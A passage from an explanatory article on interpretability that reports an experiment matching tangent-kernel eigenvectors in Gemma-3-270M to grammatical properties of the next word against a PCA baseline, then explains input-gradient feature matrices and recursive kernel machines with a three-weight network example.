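Nobody knows the full algorithm of a real language model, so Lin compared the eigenvectors with grammar instead. The model was Gemma-3-270M, which has 18 layers and 270 million weights. The sample was 1,024 short passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, in eight groups of 128 according to the next word's part of speech. A language tool also labelled properties of the word the model predicted, such as past tense or plural.

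The gradients are too large to store even at this size, so Lin used an iterative method that only requires multiplying the kernel by vectors. The kernel covered one weight matrix per layer, the one that writes the feed-forward output back into the model's main stream of activations.

For each grammatical property, Lin used half the passages to choose the best of the top 25 eigenvectors from every layer, then tested it on the other half. The comparison was with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which activations vary most, with the same number of candidates. The score is the probability that a direction ranks a random passage with the property above one without it, so 0.5 is chance:

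| Property of the next word | Best eigenvector | Best PCA direction |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| Pronoun | 0.803 | 0.752 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Past tense | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The eigenvectors did better than PCA on 13 of 14 properties. With three other random samples of passages, they did better on 14 of 14, 11 of 14 and 11 of 13. The advantage is fairly consistent, though often small. It probably comes from the factor g, because the kernel accounts for how a layer affects the output, while PCA uses only the activations.

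This factor also limits what we can conclude from the result, because all the properties describe the word the model is about to produce. The eigenvectors may therefore be especially good at detecting the form of the output, which would fit Kim and colleagues' finding about answer formats. Lin's test does not show whether the eigenvectors also capture what a passage is about.

Lin notes that the model and sample were small, the stories were unusually simple, and the results were only correlations. An eigenvector can match the past tense even if the model does not use that direction to choose a past-tense verb, and Lin did not intervene in the model to test this. Lin also did not compare the results with an untrained Gemma. The first test suggests this comparison would be worthwhile, because half of the structure in that test existed before training.

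### Gradients with respect to the input

Another line of research also uses gradients to study learned features, but with different derivatives. Radhakrishnan and colleagues take the derivatives of the output with respect to the input, such as the pixels of an image, and hold the weights fixed. They multiply each of these gradients by its own transpose and average over the training examples:

M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓf(*x*ᵢ) ∇ₓf(*x*ᵢ)ᵀ

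M has one row and one column per input coordinate, while the matrix of tangent kernel values has one row and one column per example. The large entries of M show which coordinates, and which combinations of them, affect the output most.

Unlike the input gradient, which describes how the output currently depends on the input, the gradient feature describes how changing the weights would change the output. The three-weight network, whose output is a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), shows the difference. Training on (1, 0) with target 20/9 gave a = 5/3, b₁ = 4/3 and b₂ = 0. The gradient with respect to the input is (2.22, 0) everywhere, so the output does not depend on x₂, and the only nonzero entry of M is 4.94, for x₁. Yet the input (0, 1) has a nonzero gradient feature, (0, 0, 1.67), because changing b₂ would make the output depend on x₂.

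Radhakrishnan and colleagues also use M to build kernel machines that learn features without a neural network. They fit a kernel machine with an ordinary distance-based kernel, then compute M from its input gradients. They then replace the squared distance between two inputs with (*x* − *x*′)ᵀM(*x* − *x*′), refit the machine and repeat. With the M of the three-weight network, the distance between (1, 0) and (1, 5) would be zero, because they differ only in a coordinate that does not matter. Each refitted model is a kernel machine whose coefficients do not depend on the query, but after the first round its kernel depends on the training labels.
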